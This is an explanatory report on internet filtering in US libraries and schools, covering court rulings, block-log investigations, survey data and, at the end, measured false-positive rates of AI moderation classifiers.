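This argument supports a decision to block pornography, but it doesn't justify blocking a page about Mars because its file name contains "sex". No librarian decided to leave that page out. Rehnquist relied on the override to correct such mistakes. A patron who reached a blocked site "need only ask a librarian to unblock it" or, if an adult, ask to have the filter turned off. The trial court was concerned that asking would embarrass patrons, but Rehnquist replied that the Constitution doesn't guarantee a library visit without any risk of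 embarrassment.

The plurality accepted an assurance about the override from the government's lawyer. American Libraries' *Why Recent Court Decisions Don't Change the Rules on Filtering* (2012) quotes the Solicitor General as confirming that a librarian could turn off the filter altogether and that a patron would not have to explain why, though the statute provides only that staff "may" turn it off.

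Kennedy's vote depended even more on that assurance. If a librarian would unblock a page or disable the filter for an adult "without significant delay", he wrote, "there is little to this case." If a library could not do so, or burdened adults in some other substantial way, patrons could bring an *as-applied* challenge, a lawsuit over how that library used its filter.

Breyer wanted courts to apply a standard between strict scrutiny and simple reasonableness, asking whether the harm to speech was out of proportion to the benefits. He acknowledged that filters blocked too much and too little, but he thought having to ask a librarian was a small burden. Patrons already had to ask, and sometimes wait, for books in closed stacks or from other libraries.

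The dissenters disagreed about who was at fault. John Paul Stevens thought that the 7 percent of libraries already using filters for adults had acted lawfully, but that Congress could not impose the same choice on the other 93 percent. He did not think the override solved the problem. He compared filtering to keeping much of a library's collection in "unmarked, locked rooms" that staff opened only on request, and he objected to any law that prohibited reading without official consent.

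David Souter, joined by Ruth Bader Ginsburg, would have accepted CIPA if adults could get an unfiltered computer simply by asking. He didn't think the statute guaranteed this, because it let librarians decide whether a patron's purpose was good enough. He went further than Stevens, concluding that a library could not lawfully impose such a filter on adults even by choice. Like Brinkema, he compared filtering to a library buying an encyclopedia and cutting out pages.

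### Why the same evidence led to opposite results

No justice denied that filters wrongly blocked a great deal of lawful material. The trial judges and the plurality disagreed about what a patron lost from a wrong block. The trial judges assumed a library that offered the whole internet, so every wrong block took something away. For the plurality, a library's collection was limited to begin with, and a missing page was like a book the library never bought. On that view, a library could reasonably use a filter that made thousands of mistakes.

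The two courts also used different evidence about the override. The trial court considered how unblocking worked in libraries at the time, when patrons faced delays and embarrassment. The plurality and Kennedy considered how it would work if libraries did as the Solicitor General had described. Because this was a challenge to the statute on its face, Kennedy could leave the problem of slow or reluctant libraries to later cases.

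The override helps only patrons who realize that a blocked page might be useful and are willing to ask for access. The Supreme Court had little evidence of how well this worked in libraries operating under CIPA, because the trial court's ruling had stopped the government from enforcing the library provisions.

### A library that wouldn't turn the filter off

After the 2003 decision, librarians had to work out how readily they must disable a filter. In *Lawfully Surfing the Net*, Minow advised them that the safest way to avoid another lawsuit was to minimize mistaken blocking and make the filter very easy to turn off. But Phoenix barred its librarians from removing the filter for adults. In *Please Disable the Entire Filter*, Anten argued that this policy conflicted with the decision.

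The first major test involved the North Central Regional Library District, which runs 28 small branches in rural Washington State. Its filter, FortiGuard, sorted sites into 76 categories, and the library blocked more than a dozen kinds of material, including pornography, nudity, gambling and web chat. Staff would unblock a page for everyone if they decided it suited the library's policy. They unblocked the Oregon Lottery's site, for example, but not freelotto.com, which hosts gambling. They would not turn off the filter for an adult.

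Three patrons and the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group whose magazine site *Women & Guns* the filter had blocked, sued in federal court in 2006. The federal judge first asked the Washington Supreme Court whether the policy violated the state constitution. Each side had hired an expert to measure FortiGuard's errors:

| What the expert tested | Blocked | Blocked wrongly | Wrong-block share |
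|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiffs: 100,000 random .com domains | 536 | 64 | 11.9% |
| Plaintiffs: 100,000 random .org domains | 207 | 49 | 23.7% |
| Library's log: complete web pages | 289 | 20 | 6.9% |
| Library's log: small "helper" images within pages | 1,406 | 744 | 52.9% |
| Library's log: other images | 194 | 24 | 12.4% |

The plaintiffs' expert counted only pages that FortiGuard had blocked as pornography or adult material. The library's expert used about 60,000 addresses that patrons had requested during one week in August 2007. Of the complete pages that the filter blocked, 7 percent were blocked by mistake, but the share rises to 42 percent if images are included. A missing image may be only a button or a decoration, so 7 percent is probably closer to what patrons noticed.

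In 2010 the Washington Supreme Court ruled six to three that the policy was consistent with the state constitution. It didn't try to reconcile the two experts, and held that the errors raised no problem "regardless of the disparities", since patrons could ask the library to fix them. It also allowed the library to block a whole site because of a few pages. The majority reasoned that a library doesn't have to buy a book with three pages of pornography and three hundred pages of something else, so it doesn't have to offer a website like that either. Under this reasoning, the inherited labels that kept readers from Playboy's political interviews would not count as errors.

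The court's own record gives some reason to doubt that the fix was quick enough. Between October 2007 and February 2008, the library received 92 unblocking requests. The record shows response times for 81 of them, and the library answered only 27 of those on the same day. Someone with an hour at a library computer would often have gone home without seeing the page. Kennedy's condition was that unblocking happen "without significant delay", but the majority did not discuss whether these response times met it.

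Justice Tom Chambers, dissenting in the Washington Supreme Court, argued that the majority had misread the 2003 decision. By his count, eight of the nine US Supreme Court justices had treated an adult's ability to disable the filter as critical, and only Stevens had thought it irrelevant. Correcting a mistaken block is different from turning off the filter, because a correction doesn't help an adult who wants lawful material that the library blocks deliberately. Chambers predicted that the policy would fail under the First Amendment.

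In April 2012, Judge Edward Shea of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Washington upheld the library's filtering policy as reasonable. He noted that the library served people of all ages and that only one of its branches had a partition between the children's section and the rest of the library. He conceded that the policy might frustrate some adults, but wrote that without federal funding the library probably could not offer any internet access, in an area where many people had few alternatives.

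Shea's argument about funding is weak. CIPA allows a library to disable the filter for an adult, so the library could have done what the plaintiffs wanted without losing any money. He also relied on Breyer's opinion to argue that a library is not a public forum, but he did not discuss the fact that Breyer and Kennedy relied on easy unblocking. The Center for Information Policy Research's *Internet Filtering in Public Libraries* similarly complains that the courts in this case extended and misapplied a law meant to protect minors.

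The ACLU of Washington decided not to appeal, saying that the facts of the case by then would not support an effective appeal. No federal appeals court therefore ruled on the policy, and judges elsewhere don't have to follow Shea's ruling. But the case shows that adults can't always rely on the choice the Supreme Court described. A library can refuse for years to disable its filter, and patrons who object may have to sue and may lose.

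### A filter that favored one viewpoint

A school district in Camdenton, Missouri, lost a filter case in the same year. Its filter used a free list called URL Blacklist, and the district had switched on four of its categories, including "sexuality". The plaintiffs were a student and publishers of supportive websites, including PFLAG, a national organization for the families and friends of gay people.

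In *PFLAG v. Camdenton R-III School District* (2012), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri traced the problem to how the district's filter list, URL Blacklist, was built. DMOZ, the volunteer-run web directory that Rowe and King later used in Britain, had one section on sexuality and another called "gay, lesbian, and bisexual", which included history, law and religion. More than 99 percent of the sites in each section appeared in URL Blacklist's "sexuality" category. Sites that condemned homosexuality were generally in its "religion" category, which the district did not block. Students could therefore read that being gay was wrong, but not the replies from many of the best-known supportive groups. Even Evangelicals Concerned, a supportive religious site, was under "sexuality".

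Judge Nanette Laughrey found this to be viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the government had let one side of a debate speak and silenced the other. The Supreme Court had earlier allowed the government to exclude a subject from property that is not a public forum on reasonable grounds, but not to exclude speakers because of the side they take. Laughrey therefore applied a much stricter standard than the plurality had used in 2003.

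Unusually, Laughrey treated the error rates partly as evidence of motive. David Hinkle, who had developed a competing product called CIPAFilter, tested it and URL Blacklist on 500 sexually explicit sites. URL Blacklist's "sexuality" category missed about 30 percent of them, and CIPAFilter missed 3.2 percent. CIPAFilter classified only 2.4 percent of the sites in the "sexuality" category as ones that CIPA required schools to block. Laughrey reasoned that a district interested only in obeying CIPA would have switched to a better filter, especially after the ACLU had written to it twice about the problem. The district had unblocked only the four sites named in those letters.

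Hinkle's figures call for some caution, because he was comparing a rival's product with his own and used his own to decide what CIPA covered. A cheap filter that works badly is also weak proof of bad motives, since a district might want to save money. Laughrey had more direct evidence, because a school board member had publicly worried about students reading websites that said it was "okay to be gay".

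The district pointed out that students could ask for a site to be unblocked, and that it had granted about 80 percent of some 2,000 requests, all within a day. This was faster than the process in Washington, but Laughrey found that it did not solve the problem. The request form encouraged students to enter a username based on their real name, and the student in the case said she feared that asking would lead to more taunting. Even an anonymous process would have made students wait for one side of the debate and not the other. Laughrey distinguished the 2003 case because nobody there had claimed that the filters singled out a viewpoint.

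Superintendent Tim Hadfield told the Student Press Law Center that URL Blacklist had "fixed an error" five days before the ruling and that the district had updated its servers the next day (*Court orders Mo. district to stop blocking pro-LGBT websites*, 2012). The list's maker may well have combined the two DMOZ sections by accident, but Laughrey's finding about intent concerned the district, which had kept using the list after learning what it blocked.

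Her order was a preliminary injunction, which a judge can issue before a full trial, so it is not a final finding of fact. Laughrey wrote that she would have applied the more lenient standard from 2003 if the district had excluded all material on gay and lesbian issues, favorable and unfavorable. Oddly, a school that blocked the whole subject could then have an easier case to defend than one that blocked only one side.

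### Filters as the better alternative

The government later used Stark's study to defend the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), an age-check law under which commercial publishers could face fines and up to six months in prison. The ACLU, which had fought filters in libraries, argued that filters at home would protect children better and restrict less speech than COPA would.

The Supreme Court accepted enough of this argument in 2004 to keep COPA on hold. Kennedy, writing for five justices, reasoned that filters work at the receiving end, so a parent can install one without stopping any publisher from speaking, and an adult without children doesn't need one. Filters can also block foreign sites, which are hard to reach with a US criminal law. He admitted that filters were imperfect, but said the government had to show that they were less effective than COPA, not merely that they made mistakes.

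Stevens, Souter and Ginsburg, who had all voted against CIPA, joined Kennedy's 2004 majority opinion. Breyer, who had voted to uphold CIPA, dissented, arguing that filters let pornography through, blocked valuable material, cost money and depended on parents to use them. The filter was the restriction on speech in the 2003 case but an alternative to such a restriction in 2004, and the justices had not changed their minds about how accurate filters were.

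The case then went back for trial. The government presented Stark's study there, but the ACLU cited the same figures in favor of filters. One witness had estimated that 40 percent of the material harmful to minors came from overseas. If that was right and COPA could not reach any of it, children would have remained exposed to that 40 percent even if every American publisher obeyed the law. In Stark's Google sample, SafeEyes and AOL's Mature Teen setting both missed far less than that. Norton missed more, but a parent could choose a different product.

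The trial judge permanently blocked COPA in 2007. Chambers recounts in his Washington Supreme Court dissent that the judge found the law vague and overbroad and held that it covered both too much and too little. The Supreme Court declined to hear the government's appeal in 2009.

By Stark's figures, nearly all of what the AOL setting blocked was harmless. In a challenge to public library filtering, that would have been strong evidence for the plaintiffs, at least before the trial court in 2002. It did little to help the government defend COPA, because a parent who disliked AOL's mistakes could change the setting or remove the filter, while a publisher facing prison could not opt out of the law.

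### Voluntary and mandated filtering

The First Amendment restricts the government, so it doesn't apply when a parent installs a filter or a company filters its own service, however many mistakes the filter makes. It does apply when a public library or school filters, but since 2003 the institution has usually had to show only that its choice is reasonable and doesn't favor a viewpoint. Congress can also pay libraries to filter. The plurality didn't consider this coercive because a library can turn down the subsidy, though according to Shea, the rural branches in Washington could hardly afford to.

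None of these cases involved a law that orders a private company to filter what adults read and penalizes it for refusing. CIPA attached a condition to a subsidy, and COPA punished publishers for what they put online. The 2003 decision therefore gives such a law only limited support. Four of the six justices who upheld CIPA relied on a library's freedom to choose its own collection, which a private company under a government order would not have. The other two relied on how easily an adult could get past the filter, and a law that required filtering without an override would not allow that.

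## What did filtering do to teaching and learning?

The court cases mostly concerned adults in public libraries. Students deal with filters every school day, but hardly anyone has measured what filtering does to their learning. The main evidence is block logs from 16 school districts, surveys of students and teachers, a policy study by the American Library Association and a set of school inspections in England. None of it compares the grades or test scores of students under strict filters with those of students under mild ones.

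### What the block logs contained

For *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn*, a 2024 investigation by The Markup, reporters asked 26 school districts for records of what their filters had blocked, usually over the past 30 days. Sixteen districts in 11 states supplied them, nine refused on cybersecurity grounds, and one said it had no such records and would not create them. The 16 districts' filters logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month.

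That total includes more than the pages students lost. It also counts ads, images and other parts of a page that a student might never miss. In the log from the rural Washington library district, only about 15 percent of the blocked items were complete pages. The total also includes items blocked for guests on the school network, who often get the strictest settings. For example, the records listed cdc.gov and merriam-webster.com as blocked, but officials in Rockwood, Missouri, and Manatee County, Florida, said their filters blocked such sites only for guests, such as students visiting for a debate tournament. The Markup therefore checked with the districts it highlighted, and their students, which sites the districts' own students could not open.

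The sample is not typical of American schools either. Reporters chose 15 of the 26 districts because they had banned the most library books in 2022–23, and eight more because they used the same filter, iboss.

Most of the blocks were probably correct under the districts' own rules, since the districts had chosen to block the categories that came up most often. These were games and social media, along with ads, entertainment, streaming and search engines. Pornography and nudity were not among the top ten categories in any of the 13 districts that released category data, and they made the top 20 only in Palm Beach County and Seattle. The pornography filters may still have been useful, since students who expect a block may not try to visit those sites.

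Filters still disrupted schoolwork. In Rockwood, an elementary school student couldn't open a picture of the sprinter Florence Griffith Joyner for a writing assignment, and a high school junior couldn't read analyses of the *Odyssey*. In the only two days of data that Fort Worth, Texas, released, its filter blocked search engines more than 4,500 times, education sites about 3,800 times and news sites 648 times. Forsyth County, Georgia, blocked relatively few categories, but its filter stopped two YouTube videos, a physics lesson and a clip of Picasso painting.

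Eight of the 13 districts blocked sites labeled "sex education" or "abortion", though the logs don't show which of these blocks applied to students. In Manatee County, the filter kept teachers from sex education sites too.

Only Rockwood blocked LGBTQ+ sites as a category, which its filter, ContentKeeper, calls "human sexuality". Nearly 50 sites appeared in the log under that label, and none hosted pornographic images. One was the Trevor Project, which offers suicide prevention resources for LGBTQ+ young people. Rockwood had unblocked it for high school students but not for younger ones, who could still open the Focus on the Family site. A federal judge had found a similar pattern unconstitutional in Camdenton, 150 miles away. Rockwood's chief information officer, Bob Deneau, said he had not heard of that case.

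In Katy, Texas, a student named Cameron Samuels challenged the same ContentKeeper category. Administrators rejected the complaint, but the school board overruled them and unblocked the category for high schools. The mother of two elementary school children later asked for access to the Trevor Project's website, but the board refused.

### What teachers and students reported

The best survey evidence comes from CDT, the digital-rights group. For *Out of Step*, Laird, Dwyer and Woelfel (2025) surveyed 1,316 students in grades 9 to 12, and 1,006 teachers and 1,028 parents of students in grades 6 to 12. The surveys ran online between June and August 2024. Nearly all the teachers (97 percent) and students (95 percent) said their school filtered the internet, and only those who said so answered the detailed questions.

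The slides published with CDT's report *Out of Step* (2025) include the survey questions. Students reported whether, in the 2023–24 school year, a filter had blocked content they needed for an assignment and whether they had used a workaround to avoid the filter. Teachers reported whether these things had happened with their students.

| How often in the school year | Needed content blocked: teachers | Needed content blocked: students | Workarounds: teachers | Workarounds: students |
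|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six or more times | 14% | 23% | 29% | 18% |
| Three to five times | 32% | 23% | 28% | 20% |
| Once or twice | 25% | 22% | 18% | 24% |
| Never | 25% | 29% | 15% | 36% |
| Not sure | 4% | 3% | 10% | 2% |
| **At least once** | **71%** | **68%** | **75%** | **62%** |

The teachers' and students' figures are similar but measure different things. A teacher with 100 students can answer "yes" if a filter blocked one of them. If each student had only a 1 percent chance of losing needed content during the year, the chance that at least one did would be 63 percent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The students' 68 percent is therefore more informative, and 46 percent of students said they had lost needed content three or more times. But the survey had no question about whether they finished the assignment, found another source or got a worse grade.

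It is also unclear whether the problem is growing. In the previous edition, CDT's *Off Task* (2023), nearly three-quarters of students and 57 percent of teachers said that filters made it harder to complete assignments. The rise among teachers, from 57 to 71 percent, may be due to a change in wording, because the 2023 question seems to have covered difficulty in general rather than incidents in the past year. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee 2025), the next edition, concentrates on AI and has no chapter on filtering.

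Classroom accounts show more clearly how blocked pages disrupt lessons. The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* describes a Spanish class in Northern California whose teacher had chosen links from the broadcaster Telemundo. Every link was blocked, and the class spent much of its 90 minutes on vocabulary lists and online quizzes instead. Districts often set different restrictions for staff and students, so a teacher who tests a link at home or on a staff computer still can't tell whether it will open for the class. Teachers told The Markup that this also made it hard to write lesson plans for substitutes. The teacher who had assigned Emily Dickinson's letters asked her district to unblock Archive.org, but the district refused because the site also hosts adult material, and she had to change the whole project.

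CDT's slides overstate the effect of the workarounds by describing them as "rendering these tools ineffective". A student who avoided the filter once or twice in a year was presumably subject to it the rest of the time. The survey also doesn't show what students were trying to reach. Some were certainly looking for games, but others were doing homework. Brooke O'Dell, a Rockwood sophomore, used her phone's data connection to find documents for a project on *Jane Eyre* and emailed them to herself so she could open them on her school laptop.

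CDT also asked teachers and students which subjects they thought their school was more likely to block. Depending on the subject, 36 to 51 percent named reproductive health, sexual orientation and transgender students. Education Week (2023), covering the earlier edition of the survey, reported that LGBTQ+ students were more likely to say filters got in their way.

These are impressions, and the logs only partly support them. In the 2024 survey, 28 percent of teachers said their school blocked LGBTQ+ content, but only one of the 13 districts in The Markup's sample blocked a category for it. That sample was small, but it leaned toward districts that ban books, where one would expect more such blocking. Some teachers may have inferred a policy from one or two blocked pages. Filters can also block LGBTQ+ pages under other labels, as GoGuardian's flags on the word "sexual" suggest.

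### Why schools block more than the law requires

CIPA requires schools to block only three kinds of pictures, yet most go much further. In *Fencing Out Knowledge*, Batch (2014) tried to explain why. The American Library Association published the study, which drew on earlier research, interviews with librarians and a meeting of more than 30 specialists. Neither the association nor Google, which paid for the study, was neutral. The association had lost the CIPA case, and schools were blocking Google's own services, YouTube and Google Docs, at the time.

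Part of the problem is that schools misread the law. CIPA requires a school's internet safety policy to "address" several matters besides the three kinds of pictures, including minors' access to inappropriate material, their safety in email and chat, and hacking. Overaa (2014), in *Website Blocked*, points out that the law doesn't require schools to address these matters with a filter. Schools could use lessons or supervision instead, but many block more.

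Officials also overestimate the penalty. According to people at the association's meeting, some officials believed they would lose all their federal funding or face criminal charges unless they filtered as much as possible. The penalty is only repayment of the discounts, and as of 2013 the FCC had never found a school or library out of compliance.

An official who wants to be safe has to choose from the vendor's categories, which are broader than the law's. Schools across Rhode Island blocked 89 categories. One of them, "obscene/tasteless", included text about death, bodily functions and rude behavior. The official can't see which useful pages a category contains, so blocking another one seems harmless. A district's technology director often makes the choice. Batch cites a dissertation in which Lamont Fuchs found that the attitudes of whoever controlled the filter mattered at least as much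 as the written policy.

A school that already has a filter can easily use it for other problems. In a 2012 survey by the American Association of School Librarians, 88 percent of respondents said their school filtered social networks, 74 percent chat, 69 percent games and 66 percent video services. Some schools blocked Google Docs because a student could paste a picture into a document and share it with a classmate.

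The settings then tend to stay as they are, because few complaints reach the person who could change them. Only three of the 16 districts in The Markup's investigation let students directly request access to a blocked site, and three more accepted requests through teachers. A student who finds the page on a phone has little reason to report the block. Even a reasonable request may be granted only in part. When a school counselor in Nebraska needed websites on teen suicide to help a student, the school unblocked them only for the librarian, who printed pages for the counselor.

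Batch's account is convincing about how schools come to block too much, but less so about the role of fear, because it relies on participants' observations rather than a survey of the officials who choose the settings. When Fuchs asked technology directors, administrators and teachers why schools went beyond CIPA, their reasons included managing classrooms, saving bandwidth, network security, student safety and keeping the public's trust. Most of these have nothing to do with losing federal money. Some apparent over-compliance may therefore be schools using the filter for their own purposes, with the law as a convenient explanation. Rockwood's block page, for instance, attributes the block to CIPA "or Rockwood School District", so a student can't tell which is responsible.

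The blocking of social media sites shows how unclear the law's demands can seem. The FCC said in 2011, as Batch quotes it, that "declaring such sites categorically harmful to minors would be inconsistent" with a 2008 law on teaching online safety. That means schools don't have to block Facebook, but it doesn't clearly forbid them to. The Markup nevertheless wrote that districts were flouting federal guidance by blocking whole sites.

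### The case for school filters

Administrators have a good argument that they need a filter, since in Overaa's view public schools can't afford the technology without the E-rate discount. Scott Hansen, Manatee County's chief technology officer, has worked in school IT since before CIPA. He called the early filters "terrible" but thought they were needed. He said the most widely used products now categorize sites well and few teachers ask him to unblock anything.

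If teachers make few requests to unblock sites, the filter may be working, or they may have given up asking. In Washington, D.C., an athletic trainer who works with high school students told The Markup that asking was tedious and that sites the IT department unblocked for her were later blocked again. Hansen could check which is true by giving teachers a one-click request form and counting how many more requests came in.

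Another argument for filters is that they keep students from visiting sites with pornography or violence by accident. Overaa cites research from before CIPA in which 53 percent of teenagers had visited such sites, and 91 percent of those said they had not meant to. Teenagers have an obvious reason to say so, but even if many were lying, a school would want to prevent the real accidents. Most families seem to agree, since about four in five students and parents in CDT's 2024 survey thought schools should block explicit material.

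Parents and students agreed less about distraction. Sixty-five percent of parents but only 35 percent of students wanted schools to block social media, and 73 percent of teachers said their school already did. The concern about distraction is reasonable. *Majority of students report misusing tech during school hours* (Modan, 2026) covers a Fordham Institute report suggesting that schools need stricter bans on cellphones and other personal devices because many students still use technology to cheat. But a school filter can't block sites on a phone with its own data connection, so this finding supports restricting phones more than it supports blocking more categories of sites. Filters may improve learning if they help students concentrate, but no one seems to have measured that benefit either.

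Vendors say their filters can avoid overblocking. Lightspeed Systems' *Ofsted E-safety*, a marketing page for British schools, advertises "No over blocking" but gives no error rate. Securly's filter puts sexual health and LGBTQ+ advocacy sites together in a category called "sexual content". A Securly spokesman told The Markup that the category helps schools avoid overblocking because they can allow such sites for suitable age groups. Seattle left the category unblocked, but another district could easily block every site in it with one setting.

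Some schools now use filters to block AI. In 2024, 35 percent of teachers told CDT that their school blocked ChatGPT or similar tools for schoolwork. Laird and colleagues found that the share of teachers whose school generally permitted AI rose from 36 percent in 2023–24 to 46 percent a year later. They also found that 71 percent of teachers said student use of AI gave them the extra burden of checking whether students had done their own work.

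Rubin reports in *Google Says Schools Can't Have Search Without AI* that Fairfax County, Virginia, built a browser plug-in that hides AI-generated answers in students' search results, and that filter companies have made products to suppress Google's AI summaries. Like a block on all of YouTube, these tools remove both good and bad material, because they don't judge what an answer says.

### Students with no other connection

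Blocking a page does the most harm to students who have no other way to open it. O'Dell's method requires a smartphone and a data plan, and it still wastes time. Students who have neither, and no internet at home, must do without the page or hope the public library's filter is less strict. Batch argued that CIPA therefore creates two classes of students, those with unfiltered access at home and those with only filtered access at school.

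Two surveys found a gap of this kind. In a 2013 study that Batch cites, the Pew Research Center and two partners surveyed 2,462 teachers, most of whom taught Advanced Placement courses or belonged to a national writing program. Of those teaching the poorest students, 48 percent said filters had a major effect on their teaching, compared with 24 percent of those teaching middle- or upper-income students. Only 18 percent of the teachers of the poorest students said all or nearly all their students had the digital tools they needed at home. In CDT's 2023 survey, 62 percent of teachers in high-poverty schools said filters could make assignments harder to complete, compared with 50 percent in other schools.

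These gaps may exist because poorer schools filter more strictly, or because similar filters cause more trouble where students can't finish their work at home. The surveys can't distinguish between these explanations. Milder filter settings would help in the first case, while in the second a school could also lend out mobile hotspots.

Public libraries face a similar inequality. According to Batch, about a third of them turned down the E-rate to avoid its filtering requirement. But libraries in poor communities could least afford to turn it down, and their patrons are also the most likely to have no other internet connection.

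### Does more open access teach safer habits?

Nancy Willard, who worked at a University of Oregon center for technology in education, argued in 2000 that Congress should not require filters. She told The Markup in 2024 that students who grow up with filters don't learn to judge information or to keep working when a game is one click away, and that they will need both skills as adults.

The closest thing to a test of this idea is Ofsted's *The safe use of new technologies* (2010). Ofsted, England's national school inspectorate, visited 35 schools between April and July 2009 and rated how well each taught online safety. Thirteen had "locked down" systems, in which staff had to unblock almost every site before a pupil could use it. "Managed" systems blocked fewer sites and left more decisions to the pupils.

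Inspectors rated five schools outstanding, 16 good, 13 satisfactory and one inadequate. All five outstanding schools had managed systems. Ofsted concluded that pupils in schools with managed systems knew more about staying safe. It found that pupils in locked-down schools were safe in class but more vulnerable overall, because they had too little practice in judging risks, and compared them to children who always hold a parent's hand when crossing the road. Older students in two schools complained that they spent a long time searching, found the relevant sites blocked, and then had to find a teacher or technician to unlock them.

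The schools with the best ratings unblocked sites and also taught pupils to use the web safely. Schools in one local authority taught children to ask, before they clicked, who had written a page and whether anyone could alter it. In three primary schools, pupils could cover the screen with a cartoon character if something upsetting appeared, and then tell an adult.

It is hard to credit the filter settings for the ratings of the five best schools, all of which had managed systems. A school that teaches online safety well may feel able to loosen its filter, and inspectors who thought pupils should learn to manage risk may have given higher ratings to schools that let them. Ofsted also left out schools that had failed their last full inspection, and it published no test of what pupils knew. The sample was also small. If the other 22 schools all had managed systems, the five best would all have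 been among them by chance about 8 percent of the time.

The comparison is also weak evidence about a typical American school, which blocks certain categories and allows the rest. Manatee County is closer to a locked-down system because it blocks any category without an explicit educational purpose. New Canaan High School in Connecticut is at the permissive end. Its students used Twitter for research and shared their results in Facebook groups, with guidance from teachers and librarians. Batch presents New Canaan as a model but doesn't compare its students' safety or learning with that of students at stricter schools. In 2014 she recommended comparing test scores and college entrance at schools that filter only what CIPA requires with those at schools that filter more. Such a study would have to account for family income, since poorer students may face both stricter filters and other disadvantages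 at school.

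## How often do AI moderation classifiers err?

In tests published in 2025 and 2026, moderation classifiers flagged from less than 0.1 percent to about half of the harmless text they scored. Tests of web filters produced a similar spread twenty years earlier, largely because testers chose different pages, rules and denominators. The same choices explain much of the spread for classifiers, but classifiers also work differently from filters, which affects what their error rates mean.

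### How a classifier learns a rule

Filter vendors paid people to label addresses, but language models now write many of the labeled examples from which classifiers learn. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how Anthropic trained classifiers to stop its models from helping with chemical weapons:

1. The developers wrote rules in ordinary English, which they called a constitution. It listed restricted content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as high-school chemistry.
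2. A language model without safety training wrote prompts for each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
3. Software multiplied these examples by translating and rewording them.
4. The developers added harmless prompts from contractors to reduce false positives.
5. They trained an existing language model on the whole collection until its scores matched the labels as closely as possible.

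According to the paper, the list of permitted content is essential for limiting false positives. Without it, a classifier could learn to block content simply for being about chemistry. N2H2's "Medical" and "Education" exceptions served a similar purpose.

Chatbots usually show an answer while they are still writing it, so an output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. During training, the developers minimize this penalty:

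L = λ · L_next + Σ L_BCE(y, p_t), summed over every token t

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_t is the classifier's estimate of y after t tokens. L_BCE grows as p_t moves away from y. L_next measures how well the model still predicts ordinary text, and λ sets the weight of L_next.

Because a single p_t above the threshold stops the answer, a long answer gives the classifier hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm.

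Anthropic's follow-up paper from January 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describes two ways to reduce this problem for one kind of classifier. The first averages scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word can't stop an answer. The second changes the training penalty. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph but only one becomes dangerous, the ordinary penalty pushes the shared paragraph's score toward 50 percent, because half of its labels are "harmful". The new penalty lets the classifier give that paragraph a low score, and it heavily penalizes confident alarms in harmless answers.

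### A cheap screen and a costlier check

Anthropic's 2025 system ran a large classifier on every exchange, which added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model, so its successor works in two stages. The first is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the chatbot already computes as it writes. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate language model also scores the exchange. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55 percent from the probe and 45 percent from the language model.

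In a month of traffic, the probe passed about 5.5 percent of exchanges to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. The second stage therefore cleared more than 99 percent of what it received. N2H2's reviewers similarly checked the addresses that the company's software picked out.

The second stage can correct the first stage's false alarms, but it can't catch what the first stage missed. *PGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, reports results for the company's own two-stage system. On a set of ordinary requests called Alpaca, the first stage flagged 0.215 percent of answers, and 0.056 percent (16 of roughly 28,600) were still flagged after the second. On a set of deliberately risky prompts, the second stage raised the overall score from 95.2 to 96.7, entirely by reducing false alarms.

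### Eighteen classifiers on the same test

*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 classifiers on 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese. The harmful prompts came from S-Eval, an existing safety test, and the harmless ones from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Four language models, two of them with their safety training disabled, answered the prompts. Wu and colleagues also kept the models' reasoning traces, the working notes that some models write before an answer.

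The classifiers with the best balance between the two errors did as follows:

| Text scored | Classifier | Miss rate | False-positive rate | Wrong-block share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | PolyGuard-8B | 9.6% | 9.1% | 8% |
| Reasoning traces | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 13.7% | 15.8% | 18% |
| Answers | YuFeng-XGuard-8B | 10.6% | 14.8% | 17% |

Mistakes made up a modest share of blocks only because about half of the test material was harmful. If 1 percent of real prompts were harmful and PolyGuard's other two rates stayed the same, 91 percent of its blocks would be mistakes.

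Wu and colleagues rank the classifiers by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. F1 can be misleading when so many of the test prompts are harmful, because a program that blocked every prompt would score roughly 70 to 73 percent. Meta's Llama Guard 2 scored 70.5 percent, and five other classifiers scored lower.

One of the five, the smaller version of Google's ShieldGemma, scored 49 percent. Its precision was lower than its recall, so fewer than half of the prompts it flagged were harmful, which is worse than flagging prompts at random. Such a strange result suggests that the test may not have run the older classifiers as their developers intended.

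The test's labels may also be wrong. Three large language models voted on whether each text was safe, and people reviewed a label only when no model in the majority could quote a passage to support its vote. If the three models shared a bias, the test would count a classifier without that bias as wrong. Another classifier, Octopus, learned from examples in S-Eval, which also supplied the test's harmful prompts, so it may have had an unfair advantage, as N2H2's filter did on Haselton's first thousand domains.

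Four of the developers' products also classify the harm they detect by type. The best of these, OpenAI's safeguard model, had an F1 of only 62 percent on this task, and PolyGuard-8B had 17 percent. These errors are a problem for an operator who wants a lower threshold for weapons than for financial advice, because content placed in the wrong category is held to the wrong threshold.

### Everyday requests and hard ones

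*PGuard* compares classifiers on four sets of prompts that its authors treat as harmless. Alpaca contains plain instructions, and WildChat contains what people really typed. XSTest and OR-Bench consist of prompts that sound dangerous but aren't. The table gives the percentage of prompts that each classifier flagged:

| Classifier | Alpaca | WildChat | XSTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.62% | 5.47% | 1.07% | 8.64% |
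| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.24% | 10.32% | 7.65% | 0.30% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 0.39% | 9.95% | 10.46% | 4.50% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.43% | 13.02% | 12.88% | 7.71% |
| PolyGuard | 0.55% | 14.98% | 3.82% | 8.72% |

Qwen3Guard-Gen flagged 30 times as many prompts in WildChat as in Alpaca. A vendor could accurately advertise a false-positive rate of 0.43 percent based on Alpaca, while a customer whose users write prompts like those in WildChat could see a rate near 13 percent.

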